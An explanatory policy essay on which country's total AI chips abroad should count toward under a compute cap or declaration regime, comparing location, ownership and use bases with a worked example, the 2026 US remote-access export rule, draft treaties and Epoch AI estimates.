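# Which country's total should AI chips abroad count toward? Attributing multinational and rented compute to states

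## Why one chip can be counted for several countries

Attributing AI compute to states means deciding which country's total an AI chip counts toward. Governments would need a rule for this if they agreed to limit, or simply to declare, their AI computing power. A chip is easy to attribute if a domestic company owns it, keeps it at home and uses it itself. It may be harder to attribute a chip in a Malaysian data centre that a US company owns and a Chinese laboratory rents over the internet to train a model. That chip could count toward any of the three countries' totals, and an agreement without a rule might leave it in all three or in none.

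### The parties with a claim or a duty

Malaysia is the host state because the chip is on its territory. Malaysian officials control the chip's import and the building's power supply, and as a last resort they can send in the police. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

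The United States is the home state, meaning the state of the company that owns the chip. The owner can sell or move the chip, and answers to US law wherever the chip is. The operator, which runs the data centre or the cloud service, may be another company from another country. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud firms and rents it to its own customers. The operator deals with the renter, here the Chinese laboratory, which chooses what to compute and keeps the result. The users of the finished model may live in many other countries and never use the chip itself.

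A single government can attach duties to nearly all of these parties. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, announced a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation exempts a recipient if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports.

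A separate licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule again counts a company as coming from such a country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The owner or operator of chips already in place may need a licence if the chips' use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers renting chips to train or supply models for such companies, so the rule can apply to a chip because of a company that only receives the finished model.

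One US regulation uses the chip's location, its owner's nationality and its renter's nationality, each for a different purpose. Export control can work that way because a government can base a licence requirement on as many facts as it likes. For national totals, though, the chip has to count toward one country's total, or the parties have to split it between countries in agreed shares.

### Chips, rental and the unit of account

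An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Training builds a model from data and takes a great deal of computation. Running the model takes much less computation per answer, but the total can be large for a popular service.

People who want to govern AI look to chips because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that only a handful of firms can make. The largest projects also often need thousands of chips together in one data centre that uses a lot of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is detectable, excludable (a government can deny people access to it) and quantifiable. Their argument is sound for chips as objects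 but weaker for chips as a service, because an inspector who counts the machines in a data centre does not learn who is using them that week.

Cloud rental allows a chip in one country to serve a customer in another. The customer sends code and data over the internet, and the operator's chips process them and return the results, so no hardware crosses a border. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges such access more than sufficient for training the most advanced models, though some uses, such as autonomous weapons, still need chips on site. When he wrote, in May 2026, Chinese firms did not break US law by renting US-designed chips in Southeast Asia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier taken the view that providing computing capacity is not an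 export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November regulation makes a large exception to that view.

Renting chips is also common. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, do not own the vast majority of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent from cloud companies, including hyperscalers, the few firms that build the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Whether chips are counted by owner, location or renter affects national totals only when the three are not all in the same country.

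To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead. The unit measures a chip's peak performance, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. Rental contracts are based on time, so the natural unit for them is the chip-hour, which is one chip available to a customer for one hour.

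### Compute caps, and the talks so far

A compute cap here means a limit on the AI computing capacity that may be counted for one state. Sastry and colleagues use the term differently, for physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. No agreement in force caps any state's AI compute, though researchers have published draft treaties that would.

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about which country's total a chip should count toward. In September 2026 they held an AI dialogue, the first to take place within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and chip export controls were not part of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to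 Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another round in November (for the Chinese account, see Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House named the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Little has come of it since. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written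 statement from the talks mentions this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. No account of its results appears to be public. Nothing announced so far limits either side's chips or requires either side to declare how many it has. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. There is therefore no treaty at present that could include a counting rule, and what follows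 concerns an agreement that states might one day want.

### Four sites, three sets of totals

An invented example with three states illustrates the differences. State A has the most chips, B is a smaller rival, and H hosts data centres for firms from elsewhere.

| Site | Host state | Owner | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | A | A's firms | A's firms | 800,000 |
| Site 2 | H | a firm from A | a laboratory from B (60%), H's firms (40%) | 100,000 |
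| Site 3 | H | investors from H (51%) and B (49%) | the same laboratory from B | 50,000 |
| Site 4 | B | B's firms | B's firms | 200,000 |

Sites 1 and 4 are purely domestic, so nobody would dispute which country they count toward. Site 2 is the Malaysian case on a larger scale. The laboratory's share is 60,000 H100-equivalents, about eighty times the threshold for the new US licence requirement, based on the conversion to about 750 H100 chips that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. Site 3 is a joint venture in which B's investors hold just under half.

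The simplest rule, the location basis, counts chips toward the host state. The ownership basis counts them toward the owner's home state. If owners from several states share a site, the version used here counts the whole site toward the state whose owners hold the majority. The use basis counts computing time toward the renter's state. If Site 2 runs all year, it provides 876 million H100-equivalent chip-hours, of which B's laboratory uses 525.6 million. That equals the full-year use of 60,000 H100-equivalents, so 60,000 are added to B's total.

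| Basis | A | H | B | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 800,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Majority ownership | 900,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Use | 800,000 | 40,000 | 310,000 | 1,150,000 |

Suppose an agreement sets B's cap at 250,000. B is 50,000 under the cap if chips are counted by location or by majority ownership, but 60,000 over if they are counted by use. To comply under the use rule, its laboratory would have to give up everything it rents at Site 2. The chips and the work they do are the same in each case, so the cap doesn't determine how much compute B can have until negotiators also agree on a counting rule.

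If countries only had to declare their chips, there would be no limit to break, but mismatched counting rules would still make the combined total wrong. If A declared by ownership, H by location and B by use, the three would report a total of 1,360,000 H100-equivalents, 210,000 more than exist. If A and B declared by location and H by use, 110,000 would not appear in any declaration. An analyst who compared the declared totals with the chip makers' sales could not tell whether that gap came from the mismatched rules or from a secret data centre.

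Public statistics already involve such a choice. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, and counts rented compute toward the cloud company rather than the laboratory that uses it. Its figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there and excludes whatever those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI discloses this, and also that it doesn't record which country the chips are in. In the example, its method would give B a total of roughly 200,000, which is 110,000 less than B's laboratories can use.

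### What a good rule has to do

A rule should count every chip exactly once. All three bases meet this requirement in the example because A, B and H all belong to the agreement and apply the same rule. If H were a non-party (a state outside the agreement), the chips at Sites 2 and 3 would not count toward any capped total under the location basis.

Totals should also be predictable, so that a government can know its total in advance and isn't put in breach by someone else's decision. If B's investors bought another 2% of Site 3, all 50,000 H100-equivalents there would move from H's total to B's under majority ownership, and B would reach its cap exactly without adding any chips. On the use basis, B's total would rise to 350,000 if H's firms let their contracts at Site 2 lapse and B's laboratory took over their computing time.

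The other parties must be able to check the result. This favours counting chips by location, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its power consumption is measurable. To count by ownership, inspectors have to examine company registers and shareholder agreements. To count by use, they need the operator's customer records, which are only as good as its know-your-customer checks on who the customer is and who stands behind that customer. Tan points out that a renter can hide behind a shell company or spread one training job over several data centres. The US regulation still relies on such checks, and treats a data centre's failure to supply enough information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review. The regulation is too new for anyone to say how well this works.

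Finally, a rule should make it hard for a state to lower its total while keeping the same computing power. Each basis for counting can be gamed in a different way. If chips are counted by location, B's laboratory can rent any number of them in H while B's total stays at 200,000. If they are counted by majority ownership, B's investors can take 49% of one joint venture after another. If they are counted by use, a company registered in another state can sign the rental contract.

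How much weight each test deserves depends on what the cap is for. A negotiator who wants to slow the training of powerful models will look at the 310,000 H100-equivalents that B's firms and laboratory use. A negotiator worried about a war or a broken treaty may care more about the 200,000 on B's soil, because H could close Sites 2 and 3 to B's laboratory, and the owner from A could cut off Site 2. The same worry is a reason to use the control basis, which counts chips toward the state that can decide what runs on them, even against the will of others. The tables give no total on this basis because they don't show whether H could seize Site 2 in working order before its owner shut it down.

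## Counting chips where they are installed

The location basis is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector doesn't need to know who owns or rents a chip. But a host state's total may then include a lot of computing power that the state cannot use.

### The case for charging the host

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. Nobody has tested these estimates in a real search, and they come from people who want such a treaty. Still, the smallest of the four sites in the example holds 50,000, so a rival could probably find all of them without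 help from H.

Somebody has to enter a site to count the chips inside, and the host state has the legal authority to do so. Under international law, a state may make rules for its own companies abroad, as the United States does with chip licences, but it generally can't send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, stated this limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A state needs no foreign government's permission to enforce its rules inside its own borders, and this principle of territoriality is the least disputed basis for legal authority. H's officials can therefore enter Site 2, count the racks and cut the power. A can order its firm to report what is there, but it needs H's consent to send inspectors.

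The principle concerns who may regulate a site. It is a good reason to make H responsible for an accurate count of the chips there, but a weaker reason to count them toward H's quota, since a government can report honestly on chips that belong to someone else.

Counting by location also assigns each chip to a single country, because a chip is in one place at a time, even though a joint venture may have investors from four countries and a cloud service may have thousands of customers. If B's investors buy another 2% of Site 3, or H's firms let their contracts at Site 2 lapse, no country's total changes. H's total changes only when chips enter or leave the country or are destroyed. H's customs officers and grid operator will usually know about a large delivery in advance.

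Engineers can link data centres in two countries to work on one job, so the rule has to count individual chips rather than whole clusters. The rule also works only if states agree on which country a place belongs to. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their treaty and accept inspections, much as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even then, states in a treaty with national caps would have to decide whether chips in Taiwan count toward China's total.

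### Article V of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Article V of their draft treaty is a detailed model of how a host could declare its chips. It applies to "covered chip clusters", which are sets of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents that are in one place, are connected by fast links or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many.

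The limit of 16 comes from the draft's restrictions on training, which ban runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require prior approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, undeclared set of chips could therefore train a modest model in secret, but would need years to complete a banned run.

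Each party would have to place all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" in facilities it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, it would have to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. A party planning to move chips, at home or abroad, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. For a move between countries, both governments would have to coordinate the route and the handover. Broken chips would remain in the register until the technical body had certified their destruction. Inspectors would need access to the sites. For example, the draft says they should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

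Counting chips where they are installed does not require a change of ownership. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, as long as the treaty's parties could monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and would then use them remotely. The renter's nationality makes little difference. Even customers from countries outside the treaty could rent chips in member countries, because those chips would be monitored.

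H would therefore file the declaration for Site 2. That is the natural reading of "jurisdiction" here, since the commentary describes domestic authorities finding and consolidating the chips. But the draft doesn't define the word, and its first article refers to "borders and jurisdictions" as if the two might differ. A could argue that its firm's chips in H are also within A's jurisdiction, because A's law applies to the firm abroad. If both states declared Site 2 in a register, it would do little harm, since the two declarations would list the same serial numbers and the technical body could delete one. With national caps, A and H would have to decide whose cap the 100,000 H100-equivalents count against.

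Article V sets no national quotas, so it doesn't have to settle that question. A party could host any number of chips if it declared them and followed the rules on their use. Another article would let the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, but it doesn't divide that production between countries. The draft is therefore good evidence that a register by location could work in principle. Using the same register to apply national caps would go beyond what the draft proposes.

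### What existing counts by location show

Nobody has compiled a register like this for the whole world, but there are partial counts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford research which found that only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power needed for advanced AI development. The Oxford researchers counted public cloud regions, the groups of data centres that cloud companies offer to customers under one place name. This method misses clusters that companies or governments build for their own use, and it counts a country with one modest region as a host, the same as the United States. The result gives a good idea of how few countries would have anything to declare, but not of how large their totals would be.

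Phillips Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, report that the United States hosted almost three-quarters of all advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Taken literally, this is a share of clusters, which differ in size, so it may differ from the American share of chips. It also includes clusters in the United States that foreign customers use, and excludes those that American companies have built elsewhere.

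The figure is also becoming outdated. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the same paper, and some very large projects are outside the United States. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi where the Emirati company G42 and several US partners could eventually install up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. If chips are counted by location, all of these would count toward the United Arab Emirates' total, whatever share the US partners owned or used.

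Analysts sometimes count compute by location but describe the totals as ownership. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up announced projects by the country where they will be built, and estimates that France will have 37% of Europe's AI compute by 2031, with Norway and Germany at 9% each. It then calls these countries the largest "compute owners". A data centre in Norway may well belong to an American company, so a negotiator who took the phrase literally would misjudge who could be made to switch the chips off.

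### American data centres in Mongolia

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Both declare where their AI chips are, how many they have and what they are producing, and let each other inspect, according to the interviewer's summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo. Besides spotting buildings, inspectors would trace chips through the customer records of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the scenario. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

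Up to this point the scheme resembles Article V. But in Plan A the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, and China puts its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could take or destroy its rival's new chips without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo hopes this would make a wider war less likely.

Under the location basis, those chips would count toward Mongolia and Canada. Plan A uses location to determine which side can reach the chips, but it seems to assign them to countries by something closer to ownership. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, gives the division of compute in 2040 as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for the rest of the world. Countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of their rival's reach, and these are divided according to the pre-deal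 shares of 80%, 8% and 12%. Forethought calculates that if each side destroyed the other's exposed data centres, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. This calculation works only if the chips in Mongolia count as American and those in Canada as Chinese.

Forethought presents these percentages as the state of the world in 2040, not as quotas. Plan A does limit compute, though. Kokotajlo describes a form of cap-and-trade, with tradable permits, that holds growth to about one doubling a year. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says there are also worldwide ceilings that depend on how much privacy users get. For example, computing for consumers whose data the provider doesn't keep could use no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A worldwide ceiling requires an accurate count of chips, but it doesn't require assigning each chip to a country.

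Another objection in the same critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments, short of destroying each other's data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to let countries work things out case by case. A dispute over which country's total includes the chips in Mongolia would presumably be settled case by case too.

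### Building the next site abroad

Suppose a location count is used to enforce national caps in the four-site example. A's cap is 800,000 H100-equivalents, which Site 1 already fills, and H's cap is 250,000, the same as B's. A firm from A wants to build a fifth site with 100,000. Building at home would break A's cap, but building in H would leave A's total at 800,000 and raise H's from 150,000 to 250,000. The firm could use the new chips from its offices in A, just as a cloud customer would.

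A's firms would then own 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and be able to use 900,000. H would have reached its cap even though its own firms use only 40,000, so it couldn't build a data centre for its universities or hospitals without breaking the agreement. H might be able to seize the foreign sites in a crisis, but it couldn't be sure the machines would work.

The three caps add up to 1,300,000 wherever the firms build, so the limit on the world's compute would still hold, provided that H is a party. Counting chips by location could therefore work for an agreement meant only to hold down the global total. But B's government would object if it had accepted a cap of 250,000 in the belief that A would be held to 800,000. B could also use more compute abroad, since its laboratory already uses 110,000 H100-equivalents in H, but the side that could spend more on foreign sites would have the advantage.

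Companies already choose between countries in this way. In a comparison by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most competitive places to build, largely because big projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, and would cost an American data centre more than doubling its electricity price would. Once a country has used up a national cap, new projects there are delayed indefinitely, which should push firms abroad at least as strongly as a one-year delay. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that decisions about where to build are becoming strategic as well as commercial.

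A defender of the location basis can reply that H has bargaining power, because no firm can build there without permits, imported chips and a connection to the grid. H can refuse the fifth site, or charge for the quota it uses up. It could also ask for computing time instead of money. A quarter of the new site's time would give H's own firms the use of 25,000 H100-equivalents. Kokotajlo imagines Mongolia bargaining like this, and asking for visibility into the data centres or even part-ownership of them. He thinks many countries would welcome the geopolitical power that comes with hosting.

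In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography and not as sovereign states. Kokotajlo answered a similar doubt about Canada by saying that the planners could pick another country. That answer respects a host's right to refuse, but it also shows how weak the host's bargaining position may be. If a dozen countries have quota to spare, A's firm can play them off against each other, and H may get very little for the quota it gives up. H has a stronger position when few places have both spare quota and spare electricity.

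Consent also comes too late for chips that are already installed. H approved Sites 2 and 3 when hosting them did not count against any quota, and under a new agreement they would take up 150,000 of its 250,000 from the start. Negotiators could compensate H with a higher cap, but H could sell that extra room too, and A's firms might buy it. Whatever they paid would go to H, and A's total would still be 800,000. B's complaint would remain until the agreement also counted the chips that A's firms own abroad toward A's total.

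## Counting chips for the owner's home country

The ownership basis answers B's complaint, because the fifth site adds 100,000 H100-equivalents to A's total whether the firm builds it at home or in H. A's firms already own 900,000, so A would have to negotiate a cap at least that high. B would know from the start that 100,000 of them are abroad. H's total would be only 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for its universities and hospitals.

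### The case for charging the owner

A chip keeps the same owner when it crosses a border, so if A's firm ships a rack to H, neither country's total changes. If H stays outside the agreement, counting by majority ownership would also miss only the 50,000 H100-equivalents at Site 3, whereas counting by location would miss all 150,000 in H.

The owner can also act to comply with a cap. It normally chooses its customers and decides whether to renew their contracts, and its government can order it to sell chips or stop buying them. The owner of the building has much less control over the chips. Oracle, for example, was one of several US companies rapidly expanding their data centres in Malaysia in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). It tends to lease its data centres and spends the "vast majority" of its investment budget on computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. If a Malaysian landlord owned the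 building and Oracle owned the chips, Oracle would still decide who could rent them.

Purchases also leave financial records. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a large buyer has invoices, audited accounts and often loan documents that mention them. Some technology companies use their data centres as collateral, which gives lenders reason to check who owns the equipment inside. Inspectors could compare these documents with the chip makers' sales records.

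The sales records have gaps, though, because Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors and records the delivery to them. Inspectors would have to follow the chips through at least one more sale. Nvidia's public accounts are even less useful because they divide revenue by the customer's billing address, as Notebookcheck points out. That address may belong to a subsidiary in a country that neither hosts the chips nor is home to the parent company.

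### Laws that follow a company abroad

A can make rules for its firm in H under the nationality principle, which allows a state to regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that governments invoke this principle less often than territoriality. A can enforce such rules at home, for example by fining the firm for disobeying an order.

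The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, is a well-known example of this reach. Microsoft had resisted a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. The Supreme Court was about to settle the matter when Congress changed the law, which left nothing to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. Providers must now disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if it is outside the United States. (The full provision is in Justia's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021).)

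However, the Act doesn't depend on nationality alone, because a foreign provider with enough business in the United States can also fall under US jurisdiction. The US Department of Justice maintains that the Act didn't change which providers fall under that jurisdiction. The department adds that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires every member state to have a similar power over providers in its territory. Two governments may therefore be entitled to demand the same file, and both can receive a copy, but a chip has to count toward one country's total.

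China also has laws requiring its companies to give the government access to data stored abroad, according to Richardson and colleagues. They cite the National Security Law of 2015, which obliges companies and citizens to assist the security authorities but has no clause on foreign servers as specific as the American one.

These laws all concern data, so they support the ownership basis only by analogy. If a government can make a company hand over emails from a server abroad, it can presumably make the company report how many chips it has there. But H could pass a law forbidding the report. When a US order for data conflicts with foreign law, American courts can be expected to weigh both countries' interests, according to Inside Privacy's account of a Department of Justice paper. States that agreed to count chips by owner could avoid the conflict by promising in the treaty not to block such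 reports.

### Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips

Five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026). Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Later in April, Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers' share had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An inspectorate that audited only these five companies would cover most of the world's AI chips.

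No public register of owners exists, so Epoch AI has to infer these shares. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from company accounts and typical prices. It then assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's own chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide, because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half between them.

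Epoch AI then checks the result against what the customers say they spend. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's investment budget during an AI building boom. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13%. Finally, it runs simulations that vary the uncertain numbers and reports the median result, with a range for many of the figures.

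These estimates are good enough to show that ownership is concentrated, but not to enforce a cap. Nine days after the launch, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once in Oracle's own total and once in the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%, which is close to the entire estimated total for China.

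The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips as well as the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first scales up the cases known from indictments and news reports, assuming that those cases cover about a quarter of diverted chips. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one probably sells.

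The middle estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which would raise China's share from just over 5% to roughly 8%. Epoch AI now offers smuggled chips as an optional addition to its ownership charts. A treaty inspector would have to count them, and could find them only by looking for the chips themselves, because the official purchase records list a different buyer.

The published ownership data still end in December 2025. Epoch AI has since released a separate count by location, based on customs records and Chinese production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two datasets cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable figure for American chips abroad. The 71% is also only a minimum for American ownership, because it excludes xAI,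 which had about 3%, and the cloud company CoreWeave, whose chips are in the roughly one-fifth of the world's compute that Epoch AI doesn't divide by owner.

### The study of 775 data centre projects

Richardson and colleagues looked directly at data centres outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They followed up unclear answers with ordinary searches and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth a reported $360 billion.

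The study then coded each project for 26 variables, including its operator's nationality. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
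|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 1% or less |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the value, so they tend to be large. Among projects described as having AI applications, the American share of the value is 56%. More than half of all the projects have no identified operator, perhaps because many were still at the planning stage. Among those with a known operator, the American share of the value rises to about 75%. Information on Chinese projects is scarce, which probably inflates the estimate of American influence. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have favoured government-backed projects over ordinary commercial sites.

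From these figures Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach through its territory or its companies. They take a market estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

They rightly present 76% as a first approximation. The 54% appears to refer only to hyperscale data centres, and the 48% includes sites that had not yet been built. The calculation also assumes that US companies run none of the projects without a known operator. If US companies ran 75% of those by value too, the result would be nearly 90%.

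The study codes data centres by operator, and the operator may not own the chips. Equinix, which the study lists as a US operator, mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. An Equinix building in Frankfurt could be full of German-owned chips, which an ownership count would give to Germany. The opposite mismatch is possible when a US cloud company sells computing time on chips it rents from a smaller foreign firm. The 48% is therefore decent evidence that American companies have a large role in foreign data centres, but it isn't an estimate of how many chips abroad would count toward the US total.

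### Seizure, shell companies and rental

Even if the register of owners were complete, H could override an owner's decisions by cutting the power or taking the site. A's total would then include chips that A's firm can no longer use. Defenders of the ownership basis can answer that a seizure would be obvious, and that the agreement could move Site 2 to H's total the same day. That would keep the register accurate, but it wouldn't help a government that had relied on H's low total when it agreed to the caps.

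Transferring ownership to a shell company is harder to notice. A's firm could sell Site 2 to a new company in H for a token price and lease it back, which would take 100,000 H100-equivalents off A's total without changing how the site works. Companies already split ownership for ordinary financial reasons. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centres, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site, through joint ventures or companies set up to hold a single asset. Epoch AI credits such sites to the technology company because it wants to know who controls the compute, but it doesn't apply the kind of strict legal test that a treaty would need.

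The smuggling cases show that the buyer on record may not be who ends up with the chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that lacked the capacity to use them, and allege that most went on to China through brokers. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

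The usual remedy is to look past the shell company to its ultimate parent, as the US regulation of November 2026 does, although negotiators would have to agree on how to identify that parent. This should work best for the largest owners. Google is a listed company with audited accounts, so it would be hard for it to move a quarter of the world's AI compute to a shell without its shareholders noticing. The dozens of smaller private cloud companies could hide such a transfer more easily.

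Rental raises a different problem, because even an accurate register may not show who benefits from the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, used about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Counting these chips by owner rather than user makes little difference to the US total, since the companies' main suppliers are also American. At Site 2, however, B's laboratory uses 60,000 H100-equivalents that the ownership basis counts toward A.

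Counting chips by owner gives A's government a strong reason to tell its firm to end the contract only when A is close to its cap. Each chip that the firm rents to B's laboratory then takes up quota that A's own laboratories could have used. If A has quota to spare, the firm can rent as much as it likes to B's laboratory, and when the contract ends, the laboratory will still have the models it trained.

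## Counting rented compute for the country that uses it

The laboratory keeps those models because they are files it can download to B before the contract ends. The use basis therefore counts the computing time toward B's total, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them.

### What the renter takes home

A model trained on rented chips works just as well as one trained on chips the laboratory owns. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese firms can't import the chips, but can send their data abroad, train a model there and bring the model back. A cap that ignored rental would limit the hardware a country's firms own or host, but do little to limit how capable their models become. In the four-site example, such a cap would miss the 110,000 H100-equivalents that B's laboratory rents.

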